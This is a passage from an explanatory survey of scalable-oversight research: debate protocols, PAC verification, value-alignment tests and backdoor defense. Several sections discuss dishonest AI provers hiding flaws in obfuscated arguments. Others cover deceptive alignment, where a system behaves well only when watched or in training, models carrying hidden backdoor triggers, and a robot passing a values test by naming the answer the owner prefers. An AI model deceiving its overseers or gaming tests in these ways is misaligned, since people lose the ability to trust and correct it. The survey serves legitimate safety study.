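Christiano's case for delegation, described earlier, was that people can usually confirm a flaw once somebody has pointed it out. Obfuscated arguments don't contradict this, but they leave nobody able to point out the flaw. They also undermine the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for debaters with realistic limits. According to UK AISI, a dishonest prover can produce an obfuscated argument in polynomial time, while an honest one would need exponential time to refute it. Its 2025 agenda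 says theory therefore predicts that debate will not reliably train systems to be even approximately honest.

The evidence for this failure comes from human debaters and from mathematical models. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether obfuscated arguments also arise when AI systems debate. Experiments with current systems may not be able to settle this, since Irving told 80,000 Hours that their debates lose accuracy and break down after a few turns. Finding no obfuscated arguments in such short debates would be weak evidence that more capable debaters wouldn't produce them.

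Irving thinks any method in which AI systems help supervise other AI systems, not just debate, has a good chance of running into this problem once those systems are too capable for people to supervise reliably. He names constitutional AI as an example. UK AISI was optimistic in its agenda about finding ways to reduce the problem, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a protocol for doing so in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. But in the 2026 interview, Irving still said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

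## Which arguments can be checked by sampling a few of their steps?

A dishonest prover could pass off the 10,000-clause contract as acceptable by lying about a single clause. Suppose the question is instead whether most of the clauses favour the buyer, and the lawyer would say that 4,000 do. To support a claim that most do, the prover has to misreport the lawyer's judgment on more than 1,000 clauses, or about one in ten. If the verifier picks 30 clauses at random and asks the lawyer about each, it will miss every lie only about 4% of the time.

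Thirty questions are enough because the true answer would stay the same despite a few hundred mistakes about individual clauses, so supporting a false answer takes many lies. Between 2023 and 2026, theorists developed several protocols that rely on this tolerance for error.

To check a simple majority, the verifier could ask the lawyer about a few hundred random clauses, without needing a prover. A prover is more useful when each answer affects what to ask next, because the verifier then can't know which questions matter without doing the whole computation.

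### Writing out every step

In doubly efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, one debater, Alice, does the whole task in writing, in steps a person could check. The other, Bob, either accepts every step or names one that he says is wrong. The judge examines only that step. For a task of T steps, the honest debater does roughly T log T work, and the number of questions for the human judge doesn't grow with T. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

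If people always gave the same answer to the same question, Alice's argument could be checked even if a single wrong step would change its conclusion. Bob could redo every step, so he would find one mistake among a million. Alice also can't use an obfuscated argument, in which the flaw is hidden in a part that is never written out.

But people's judgments vary. In one of the paper's examples, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice states the probability that a person would call a given study flawed, say 75%. The debaters then draw a random number to decide whether the study counts as flawed in the rest of the review. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks many people whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

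A dishonest Alice could now bias every estimate slightly. Over 1,000 judgments, errors of a tenth of a percentage point could add up to a completely different conclusion. Yet it would take hundreds of thousands of answers to distinguish a probability of 75% from one of 75.1%. The protocol therefore assumes the task is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than K × δ.

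The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. In the most fragile tasks, K is about as large as T, and the judge would do better to check every step. The constants are also too large for practical use. Even when K is 1, the published version has the judge collect millions of answers to the one disputed question.

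A more basic limitation is that Alice has to write out the entire argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable AI might do computations that no person could check even by reading a long transcript.

### Estimating where the error is

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets Alice write out only part of her argument. She splits her claim into a few sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks a sub-claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She then splits that sub-claim in the same way, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Alice earns a reward equal to the size of Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses that amount if she was wrong.

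In the earlier example, the number N has two secret prime factors. Alice claims that N has no divisors and splits the possible divisors into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain the smaller factor. Bob knows that a divisor exists but not where it is, so he gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If the judge could check that range directly, Alice would be right nine times in ten, gaining 0.1 each time, and wrong once in ten, losing 0.9, so her average gain would be zero. Bob had to find the divisor to win in the original form of debate, but here he only needs to be no more uncertain about its location than Alice is.

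Alice also earns a reward for correctly predicting that Bob's estimate for a claim will not match what his estimates for its parts imply. These rewards grow with each level. If Bob underestimates a true claim, he must eventually contradict either himself or the judge, and an honest Alice then gains more than she has lost so far.

Even so, Bob could defeat a delicate argument by doubting each part of it slightly. An honest Alice therefore needs a ρ-stable argument, meaning that if each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. The original preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem incorrect. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors of a revision dated July 2026.

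The protocol needs stability only to protect true claims. Bob can still counter a false claim when the argument for it is unstable. But Alice may lose even when she is right if she can find only unstable arguments.

The upper bound on Bob's computation grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

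The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find Bob's strategy. The proof constructs it with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and obtaining those could take exponential computation. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. UK AISI thinks an exponential-time procedure is probably unavoidable in such a proof and invites researchers to show otherwise.

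If training succeeds, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. This guarantee requires that, on all but a very small share of questions, she can answer every sub-claim and her arguments are stable. With ρ = 4, three levels of splitting and a target of 95% correct answers, each condition can fail on at most one question in 25,600.

### One prover and a random sample

Chen and colleagues use a similar idea to do without Bob. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Robust computations are among the special cases that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's theorem leaves open.

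In the version for robust computations that takes the least work, the prover runs the computation and records each question to the oracle along with its answer. It commits to this record by sending a short fingerprint of it, and uses Kilian's method to prove that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier then opens 2/ε random entries and checks their answers with the oracle. If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the entries must be wrong. With ε = 1%, the verifier opens 200 entries and has about a 13% chance of missing every error. It can repeat the protocol to reduce this risk.

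This version relies on a cryptographic assumption. Chen and colleagues also give versions secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, but in those the verifier's work grows with the size and depth of the computation.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids both drawbacks by relying on the prover being an AI model. The verifier can save the model's state, ask it one question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first question. The verifier therefore doesn't need a fingerprint to stop the model from changing its record. After reading the circuit once, the verifier asks the oracle a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, and its other work depends mainly on the length of the input and output. The method fails if the model can keep notes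 somewhere that the verifier does not reset.

The protocol was tested with the classifier of handwritten digits that served as judge in the original debate experiment. The largest computation consulted the classifier about 67 million times, yet the verifier needed only about 76 queries to reduce the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion. At this size, the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly. But if the verifier samples at random, 76 queries can achieve that error rate only when a false result requires about 30% of the answers to be wrong, which is likely to be true of few real arguments.

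Chen and colleagues also cover a case in which the computation can be arbitrarily fragile, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial encoding all its questions and another encoding all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, asks the prover for the value of each polynomial there, and queries the oracle once. As in the sum-check protocol, two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so one query almost always catches a lie. This could work for a database, which can be rewritten as a polynomial, but a person can't answer questions about random points.

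As in the classical protocols, the verifier must already have a description of the computation. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to check tasks that people do not know how to do. Many alignment problems are like this, since nobody can yet write down the steps for judging whether a design for a very powerful AI is safe.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probability estimates with a measure of fragility called fractional block sensitivity. Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept her claim if a majority of the 99 papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice must say which papers meet both conditions.

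If Alice claims that at least 50 papers support a finding and the claim is false, then at most 49 papers support it. If she lists 66 papers, at least 17 of them are therefore wrong, and Bob has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of finding a wrong one by checking a single paper at random. But if she lists only 50, the claim can be false with only one wrong entry, and Bob's chance can be as low as one in 50.

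In arguments other than majority votes, some sub-claims may matter more than others. The general calculation of sensitivity gives each sub-claim a weight, so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible total weight of all the sub-claims, and linear programming finds the weights that give it. With 66 listed papers, each one gets a weight of 1/17, because it takes at least 17 errors to reverse the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If errors have reversed the conclusion and Bob picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ.

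The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states whether each one is true. Her answers must support the original claim under a rule that everyone accepted at the start.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random according to the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
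4. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim.

If Alice's original claim is false, she has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of having to defend another false answer, so a single debate with d levels catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows how quickly this probability shrinks when each claim has 99 parts and the debate has three levels.

| Method | Sensitivity at each level | Debates or checks |
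|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 66 of 99 said to be true | About 4 | 4³ = 64 debates to catch a lie once on average |
| Sampling, 50 of 99 said to be true | 50 | 50³ = 125,000 debates to catch a lie once on average |
| Checking every final sub-claim | Not applicable | 99³ = 970,299 checks |

When the sensitivity is 4, the judge needs about 300 debates to have a 99% chance of catching a lie, and each debate ends with one human judgment. That is far fewer judgments than 970,299, but still a lot of human attention for one question. The honest Alice also has to know the answers to all 99 sub-claims at every level the debate reaches.

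The 2025 protocol covers the same class of problems, because an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. But the newer protocol has stronger guarantees.

Prover-estimator debate guarantees that for every strategy Alice might adopt, Bob has one that keeps her from gaining by false answers. The strategy Bob needs may depend on Alice's in complicated ways, so a Bob trained against one Alice may fail against another. Game theorists use the concept of a Stackelberg equilibrium for situations like this, in which one player commits first and the other responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he can keep up with her.

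Under the new rules, Bob can use the same sampling method against any strategy of Alice's, and Alice wins whatever Bob does if her claim is true and her argument is stable. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, one that is best against every opponent. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

The older guarantee is also about averages, so an Alice who is right on 95% of questions satisfies it even if her errors fall on the questions that matter most. The new guarantee is worst-case, so a false answer to any question has at least a fixed minimum chance of being exposed. This is an advantage in safety work, where a single wrong answer might be catastrophic, but it depends on someone running enough debates on the question that matters.

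### A limit for black-box judgment

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels and every final sub-claim involves a different question, a checker that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d queries. The three-level example would need at least 58 queries when ρ is 4 and 112,500 when ρ is 50.

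The reason is that a fragile argument has many sets of answers that would each reverse the conclusion if changed. A checker that asks only a few questions will rarely ask about at least one of these sets. If the judge's answers were different on exactly that set, the checker would almost never notice. The proof holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and talk to Alice as much as it likes.

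The limit applies to Bob and the judge together. In doubly efficient debate, the judge answers only one question, but Bob has to predict her answers to all 970,299. An AI with enough computing power could save people's time by doing Bob's checking.

A protocol could get below the limit only by using some structure in the judgments. In the low-degree polynomial example, structure lets the verifier use only one query, however fragile the computation is. But Li and colleagues think it implausible that such algebraic methods could be adapted to human judgment.

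Weaker kinds of structure might still help. Chen and colleagues suggest studying oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate. A checker that could reliably predict most of a person's judgments would need to ask the person only about the rest. But it would need some assurance that its predictions were right in the cases a dishonest prover might choose. Nobody has yet shown that human judgment has enough structure to provide this.

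### Is reasoning about values stable?

Li and colleagues consider their restriction natural because an argument made of many fuzzy judgments should be suspect if one small error would reverse its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions fall into two groups. Some would be answered by mathematical arguments, in which every step has to be right, and these could come with proofs that Lean can check. The rest would be answered by weighing many pieces of imperfect evidence, which debate could handle.

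Sampling suits some questions about values better than others. Some involve weighing many considerations, such as whether a new hospital would do more good than a new road, and a clear answer may still be right despite several mistakes. But people also treat some things as vetoes. A plan with 99 steps is unacceptable if any one of them would kill someone. The claim that every step is acceptable therefore has a sensitivity of 99, and sampling takes no less work than checking each step. The same is true of the claim that no input makes a system behave dangerously. Yet whether a step is acceptable can be a fuzzy judgment that no proof in Lean could settle.

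One misjudgment can also reverse a close decision, such as when 50 of 99 considerations favour a policy and 49 oppose it. A debate with a low sensitivity limit would reject Alice's argument even if she was right. Rejecting it is reasonable if people can safely leave the question open, but sometimes they have to choose whether to adopt the policy.

UK AISI expects nearly every real computation to have at least one fragile point. For example, an AI may first restate a vague question more precisely and then gather plenty of evidence on the restated version. If the restatement is wrong, the evidence is about the wrong question.

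UK AISI wrote before the definition of stability was corrected. Under the corrected definition, a single fragile step is manageable if it has few parts. For example, a conclusion that depends on both the restatement and the evidence has a sensitivity of only 2. If the two levels below it have a sensitivity of 4 each, a debate catches a lie at least one time in 32. That minimum is much lower when there are many fragile steps, or when one of them has many parts.

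Redundancy might make some fragile steps more stable. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or putting it to several people and taking the majority answer. If each of five people has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But UK AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. If people always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, however many are asked.

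UK AISI also warns that an AI could offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. Suppose 60 of Alice's 66 papers rely on one flawed dataset. Bob will almost certainly pick one of them within a few tries, but he wins only if the judge recognises the flaw. All four kinds of protocol take the judge's answers as the standard of truth, apart from random variation in the 2023 version. If the judge would overlook the flaw in all 60 papers, repeating the debate will keep producing the same wrong answer.

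## Can a learned system be checked for less than it costs to train?

The protocols described so far start from a written procedure, and the verifier checks that the prover followed it. A trained system has no such procedure. A company that trains a model to spot tumours in scans cannot list the steps the model should take. It knows only that the model's answers should be right for most new patients. Anyone with a copy of the model can read its internal numbers, but proving that a neural network never misbehaves is hard in the worst case, as the result on ReLU networks showed.

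Checking a trained model by training a second one and comparing the two would cost a buyer about as much as training the first. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who claims to have collected plenty of good data and trained a good model. The buyer wants to check this with far less data and computation than the seller used.

A proof that the seller ran the training program correctly would not show that the model performs well. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that the seller may have used skewed data, and that a model can perform badly even if it was trained exactly as prescribed. They therefore look for proofs about the finished model.

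### Could another model do much better?

PAC verification builds on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a 1984 definition of learning. In PAC learning, a learner receives random labelled examples, such as scans marked "tumour" or "no tumour", and picks a rule for labelling new ones. It succeeds if, with high probability, its rule's error rate is at most ε above the lowest error rate of any rule in a given class. In PAC verification, a prover proposes the rule, and a verifier with its own small supply of random examples decides whether to accept it. The usual requirements of completeness and soundness apply.

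The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible its class of possible rules is. The VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility as the largest number of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. A class of rules that apply one cutoff to a blood test has d = 1, while a class that allows a separate cutoff for each of 10,000 hospitals has d = 10,000.

If the class contains a perfect rule, the verifier can check a proposed rule by trying it on random cases and counting the mistakes. A thousand cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points, however flexible the class. In general, checking to within ε takes O(1/ε²) cases, whereas learning takes Ω(d/ε), meaning at least a fixed multiple of d/ε, where d measures the flexibility of the class. Since d can be arbitrarily large, learning can take arbitrarily many times more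 cases than checking for the same ε.

Usually no rule is perfect. If the proposed rule is wrong 16% of the time, that might be the best possible, or another rule in the class might be wrong only 2% of the time. Testing the proposed rule alone can't show which is true, because "no rule does much better" is a claim about every rule in the class.

For some classes of model, the seller can supply a short piece of evidence that a model's error rate is close to the lowest in its class. Suppose a clinic flags every patient whose blood test score is at or above a cutoff. The seller proposes a cutoff of 50 and reports two figures: 8% of patients are ill but score below 50, and another 8% are healthy but score 50 or more. A lower cutoff would still flag all of those healthy patients, and a higher one would still miss all of those ill patients. Every cutoff is therefore wrong for at least 8% of patients,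 so the seller's error rate of 16% is at most twice the lowest possible. With a thousand patients, the buyer can check both figures to within about two percentage points.

The seller supplies two figures for each of the 10,000 hospitals, but the buyer doesn't have to check them one by one. A statistical test can check a claimed distribution over d categories with only about √d random samples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a verifier can confirm that a rule's error rate is within about a factor of two of the lowest possible using Õ(√d) samples (the tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors). A learner allowed the same leeway needs Ω̃(d) samples. So does a buyer who estimates the lowest possible error rate without the seller's figures, which shows that those figures make the smaller sample possible.

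Checking a rule does not always take fewer samples than learning it. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class of rules that takes Õ(d) samples to learn and at least Ω(d) to check, if the verifier draws random samples and has to end up with a rule from the class. In the hard case, the right label is always 1, and every rule mislabels exactly half of the possible inputs. The best rule is the one whose mislabelled inputs occur least often. To recognise it, the verifier has to learn how often different inputs occur, which takes about as many samples as learning the rule.

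Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that when the class may not contain a perfect rule, verification reduces the number of samples needed at most quadratically. For every class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs Ω(√d) samples. Suppose there are 10,000 possible cases, and a coin toss decides the label each time a case comes up. No rule can then be right more than half the time, and an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of this. If the labels instead follow some rule in the class, a dishonest prover could send the same messages, and only the verifier's own samples could reveal the deception. But if every sampled case is different, labels that follow an unknown rule look like coin tosses. The verifier has to draw some case twice and see whether the labels match, and it needs about 118 samples for an even chance of drawing a repeat.

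| Class of rules | Samples to learn | Samples to check with a prover |
|---|---|---|
| Any class, if one of its rules is perfect | Ω(d/ε) | O(1/ε²) |
| d cutoffs, to within a factor of two of the best | Ω̃(d) | Õ(√d) |
| Unions of d intervals | Ω(d) | Õ(√d) |
| The class built to be hard to check | Õ(d) | Ω(d) |

The result for unions of intervals is also by Mutreja and Shafer. Such a rule might list the ranges of doses at which a drug works. In their protocol, the honest prover uses about d² samples, more than it takes to learn the rule. They also define a weaker check, in which the verifier confirms only that the model is about as good as one that a particular algorithm would have produced. This suits everyday machine learning, where training programs are rarely guaranteed to find the best rule.

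### Cheaper data and fewer human labels

A verifier can sometimes use data that is easier to obtain than the data the learner needs. Some learning methods must choose cases and ask for their labels, as a chemist chooses which compound to test next. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol in which the prover makes these queries and the verifier sees only random examples. It covers functions that are sums of a few simple patterns, each depending on whether an odd or even number of switches in some group are on. Learning such functions from random examples alone is widely believed to be infeasible. The verifier catches lies by including cases whose labels it already knows in the list of queries it sends the prover.

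Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* that if the verifier hides one known case among Q queries, a prover who lies about one query goes undetected with probability 1 − 1/Q. The verifier therefore has to repeat the check about Q times. In their improved protocol, the number of examples the verifier needs doesn't grow with the number of switches.

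Hiding cases with known answers can also reduce the number of labels needed, which matters when people have to supply them by judgment. In another protocol by Gur and colleagues, the verifier sends the prover a large shuffled batch of cases and already knows the right labels for (8/ε) × ln(2/δ) of them, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The prover labels the whole batch, and the verifier rejects if the prover gets any of the known cases wrong. With ε = 5% and δ = 1%, people have to label about 850 cases, no matter how flexible the class is.

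The prover then proposes a rule and uses the layered-circuit protocol described earlier to prove that the rule is close to the best for that batch. The honest prover has to compare every rule in the class to do this, which is impossible when the rules are large neural networks. In an older version by Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier itself trains on the batch, which saves labels but not computation.

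Like the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, PAC guarantees concern average error, so a model that fails disastrously in one case in a million will almost certainly pass. They also cover only cases like those the verifier sampled. Even the best rule in its class can be too inaccurate to use.

### Asking a robot about its values

We could learn more about how a system would behave in untested situations by checking its goals. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short list of questions that works for any robot, much like a driving test. They represent a person's values as a reward function, which gives each situation a score. A robot is exactly aligned in an environment if its behaviour always earns the highest total reward possible under that function. They assume that the robot pursues its own reward function and that both functions are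 weighted sums of the same known features.

Suppose a garden robot's reward depends on two features, how many path squares it crosses and how many flower-bed squares. Let p and f be its scores for each square of path and flower bed. The owner's scores are p = −1 and f = −5. The robot faces two choices in this garden:

- **The gate.** It can cross four path squares, or one path square and one flower-bed square. The owner prefers the path, by −4 to −6. The robot agrees if 4p > p + f, which means f < 3p.
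- **The shed.** It can cross eight path squares or one flower-bed square. The owner prefers the flower bed, by −5 to −8. The robot agrees if f > 8p.

If we plot p against f, each condition describes a half-plane bounded by a line through the origin. The two half-planes overlap in a wedge where 8p < f < 3p. Any robot whose scores lie in this wedge makes both choices as the owner would, including one with p = −2 and f = −9. A robot with p = −1 and f = −2 tramples the flowers on its way to the gate, and one with p = −1 and f = −10 takes the long way to the shed. Scores of 0 for everything also lie outside the wedge, since they give the robot no reason to prefer the owner's route.

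The owner can query the robot for its preferred route in each case, or get its scores for the two kinds of square and check the inequalities. Either method settles the matter without working out everything the robot would do.

With more features, the half-planes become half-spaces, one for each comparison between a best action and a worse one. Linear programming can remove the redundant comparisons. With k features, k questions about the robot's rewards are enough to recover its weights. A robot that satisfies all the conditions is aligned, though in general a robot that fails some of them might be aligned too. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, and two preference questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions.

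Checking a robot's values can also take fewer questions than learning them. If a tester can design environments and see the robot's complete plan for each, two environments are enough to test whether the robot is aligned, to within a chosen margin, in every environment with the same states and reward function. An earlier method for learning the reward function itself needs a number of environments that grows logarithmically with the number of states.

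Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. Suppose the garden robot's reward also depends on whether anyone is watching, and the owner doesn't know this. If both questions describe routes in full view of the house, the robot could pass the test and still trample the flowers at night. They respond that features can be as complex as a neural network can learn, and that robots can now detect when their own features fail to explain what a person wants. Such detection may help a robot discover a feature it lacks, but it doesn't help the owner discover a feature that only the robot has.

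The test also relies on honest answers, because a robot could pass by working out which route the owner prefers and naming that one.

Watching what the robot does avoids this problem, but Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is then impossible. A robot may choose its actions partly at random, so one good action doesn't rule out a bad one later in the same situation. They suggest rules of thumb for choosing revealing situations, and the best rule was almost always right in simple grid worlds.

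People can seldom write down their values as numerical scores. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from preferences between pairs of short drives. When a program with a known reward function supplied the preferences, the best tests made no mistakes, and one of them used only six questions. In a small pilot with real human preferences, the test was right 72% of the time.

### Noticing a hidden trigger

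A robot that spares the flowers only while someone is watching resembles what alignment researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a system cooperates only when it detects signs that it is in training. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a simpler problem as an analogy. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. They ask whether noticing the trigger when it arrives is easier than learning the model's behaviour from examples, and define the problem as a game:

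1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class.
2. Chance selects one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but disagree with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

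A class is defendable if some method lets the defender win almost every time. The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could make the original and altered functions interchangeable, and the defender could only guess.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension d, as it does for learning. The defender's chance of winning can approach 1 exactly when ε becomes much smaller than 1/d. The defender learns a fresh function from random examples labelled by the suspect one, checks whether the two agree on the input in question, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. A small enough sample will usually contain none of the altered inputs, so most of the fresh functions won't inherit the backdoor. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, samples of about 200,000 examples give the defender a chance of winning of roughly 98.5% or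 better.

That method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that every class learnable in polynomial time is also defendable in polynomial time. The converse is false, at least if programs can consult a random oracle.

Decision trees show how defence can take less computation than learning. A decision tree asks one yes-or-no question after another until it reaches an answer. If the inputs are random strings of bits, each question splits them in half, so an answer reached after n questions applies to a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of inputs. Suppose the original tree answers the trigger after j questions and the altered tree after k. The trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺ᵏ⁾ of inputs. If the backdoor changes the answer on at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs, about one in a trillion, then j + k is at least 40, so at least one path has 20 or more questions.

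In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of following a path of 20 or more questions, so the long path is almost certainly in the altered tree. The defender can run the suspect tree once and raise the alarm if the path is that long, whereas any learning algorithm would need many examples.

This defence uses how the tree reaches its answer, which examples of its behaviour would not reveal. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, some programs can hide planted behaviour from every efficient defender, even one who can read the whole program. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under similar assumptions that some language models cannot be made safe by efficient filters that lack access to their internals. Both results, like the earlier hardness results, concern worst cases. Christiano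 and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce the kind of program in their proof, but more plausibly could produce something obscure in a looser sense.

Christiano and colleagues ask whether any natural class of functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and UK AISI lists this question as a central theoretical challenge. The example with a random oracle is contrived, and as far as Christiano and colleagues know, nobody has determined whether decision trees are efficiently learnable from random examples. They propose circuits with few layers as a candidate. Such circuits are hard to learn under a standard assumption, but it is not known whether they are efficiently defendable.

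The answer matters because a defence based on learning may be circular. If training made a system deceptive, training another system on its answers might reproduce the deception. Real deception would also lack the random trigger that lets the defender win the game. But developers can examine the training data and the whole training process, which the defender cannot. Christiano and colleagues hope this information could make detection feasible even for a system that is hard to understand.

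Every check in this section that takes less work than training relies on more than a sample of the system's behaviour. The buyer had a seller's figures to check, the garden's owner knew which features the robot's goals depended on, and the defender could read the decision tree. The developers of a large language model can read its weights, but they can interpret only part of them, and nobody has a complete list of the features its goals depend on. A cooperating prover may be easier to obtain, but the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues relied on a handwritten verifier, and nobody knows how to write one for the claim that a model's goals are safe. *Neural Interactive Proofs* suggests combining a trained prover with access to the model's internals, but leaves that to future work.

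## Can values be written down before the optimiser is built?

Developers cannot yet read a trained model's goals from its weights. They also don't write those goals down beforehand, because training produces the system and its goals together. Some researchers instead want to define a goal in mathematics that any AI could safely pursue, however capable it was, before building an optimiser to pursue it. People could then examine the goal before the optimiser existed.

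This plan divides alignment into choosing a goal and getting a system to pursue it. The researcher Alex Turner thinks this division turns one hard problem into two harder ones. Choosing the goal is difficult because nobody can write down everything people value, so the main proposals define the goal indirectly, by describing a process that would work out what those values are. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, for example, defines the value of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it to be after an ideal process of reflection.

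A definition can be exact even if nobody can calculate the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares a goal defined this way to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰". That phrase defines one whole number, although no computer will ever count the primes.

### A person, a computer and a number

The best-known indirect proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, put forward in 2004. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Yudkowsky described the idea in ordinary language and didn't specify how to represent a person's wishes or calculate how they would change, so there is no formula to check.

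Christiano tried to supply a formula eight years later. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, took the last two words of his title from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He didn't consider his proposal an adequate solution, but he believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his summary of the proposal, and the discussion that followed it explain how the definition works:

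1. Researchers collect detailed brain scans of a volunteer. H is the mathematical model of a brain that an exhaustive search would pick as the explanation of the scans.
2. T is an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. It is no more mysterious than a formal description of an ordinary programming language with the limits removed.
3. The definition connects H to T, so that the modelled person can write programs and read the results. The person could build a pleasant place to live, create colleagues by simulating other people, and spend centuries thinking about what should happen to the world.
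4. The process ends with a number between 0 and 1, called U. The AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

U is the result of a fixed calculation, so an AI cannot change it. But the people inside the definition have unlimited computing power, so they can simulate worlds like ours, including the AI. The AI's decision is also the result of a calculation, so its simulated copies will make the same decision. If the people inside would output a high number on seeing the AI treat its world well, the AI has a reason to do that.

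The AI only has to reason about how the process would turn out, without anyone ever running it, much as we can predict that a thoughtful person would still oppose torture after a century of reflection.

Even so, the definition has to allow for accidents. If the modelled person starts a program that never stops, U is undefined. T could cut off any program after, say, a million years, but the person might eventually need to run something longer. One participant in the discussion suggested giving T an instruction that reveals whether a program halts. No real computer could have such an instruction, but a definition can include it because nobody has to build T. The instruction would, however, make U somewhat harder for the AI to reason about.

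### Would the person reach good conclusions?

Several critics doubted that this person would produce anything we would want. Someone with complete control over their surroundings might create an attractive companion, then further amusements, and put off the question forever. They might go mad, or decide that their own interests matter most and have the AI serve the simulated people instead of the biological ones. Christiano conceded that a person's values could change in this setting. He expected his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people to change if he discovered he was in a hypothetical situation.

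*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that technical choices in the model would affect its moral conclusions. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, which is a reason to leave it out, but knowing how it feels may be part of what makes people care about others who go hungry. Someone also has to decide whose brain to scan and how long the process should run. The essay describes the value decisions as "simply hidden in implementation decisions". It allows that any careful thinker might arrive at the same values, whatever the starting point, but says this isn't likely enough to risk the future on.

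These are all doubts about validation. Christiano thought an advantage of the proposal was that critics could now state such doubts concretely. But a precise definition does not settle them, because they concern what a person would do in circumstances nobody has been in.

### Finding a question inside the universe

Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", is meant to avoid both the brain model and the strange surroundings. A computer generates a large file of random data, the "question". A real person in an ordinary room then has a fixed time to write another file, the "answer". The AI's goal depends on what the person would have answered if the question file had contained something else. The real answer doesn't matter, because the random question means nothing.

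Leake chose files because they are easier to define than physical things. To specify mathematically that an AI should make diamonds, we would need a definition of "diamond" that still worked if the AI discovered that physics was quite different from what we believed. A file is a long string of bits, which stays the same under any theory of physics.

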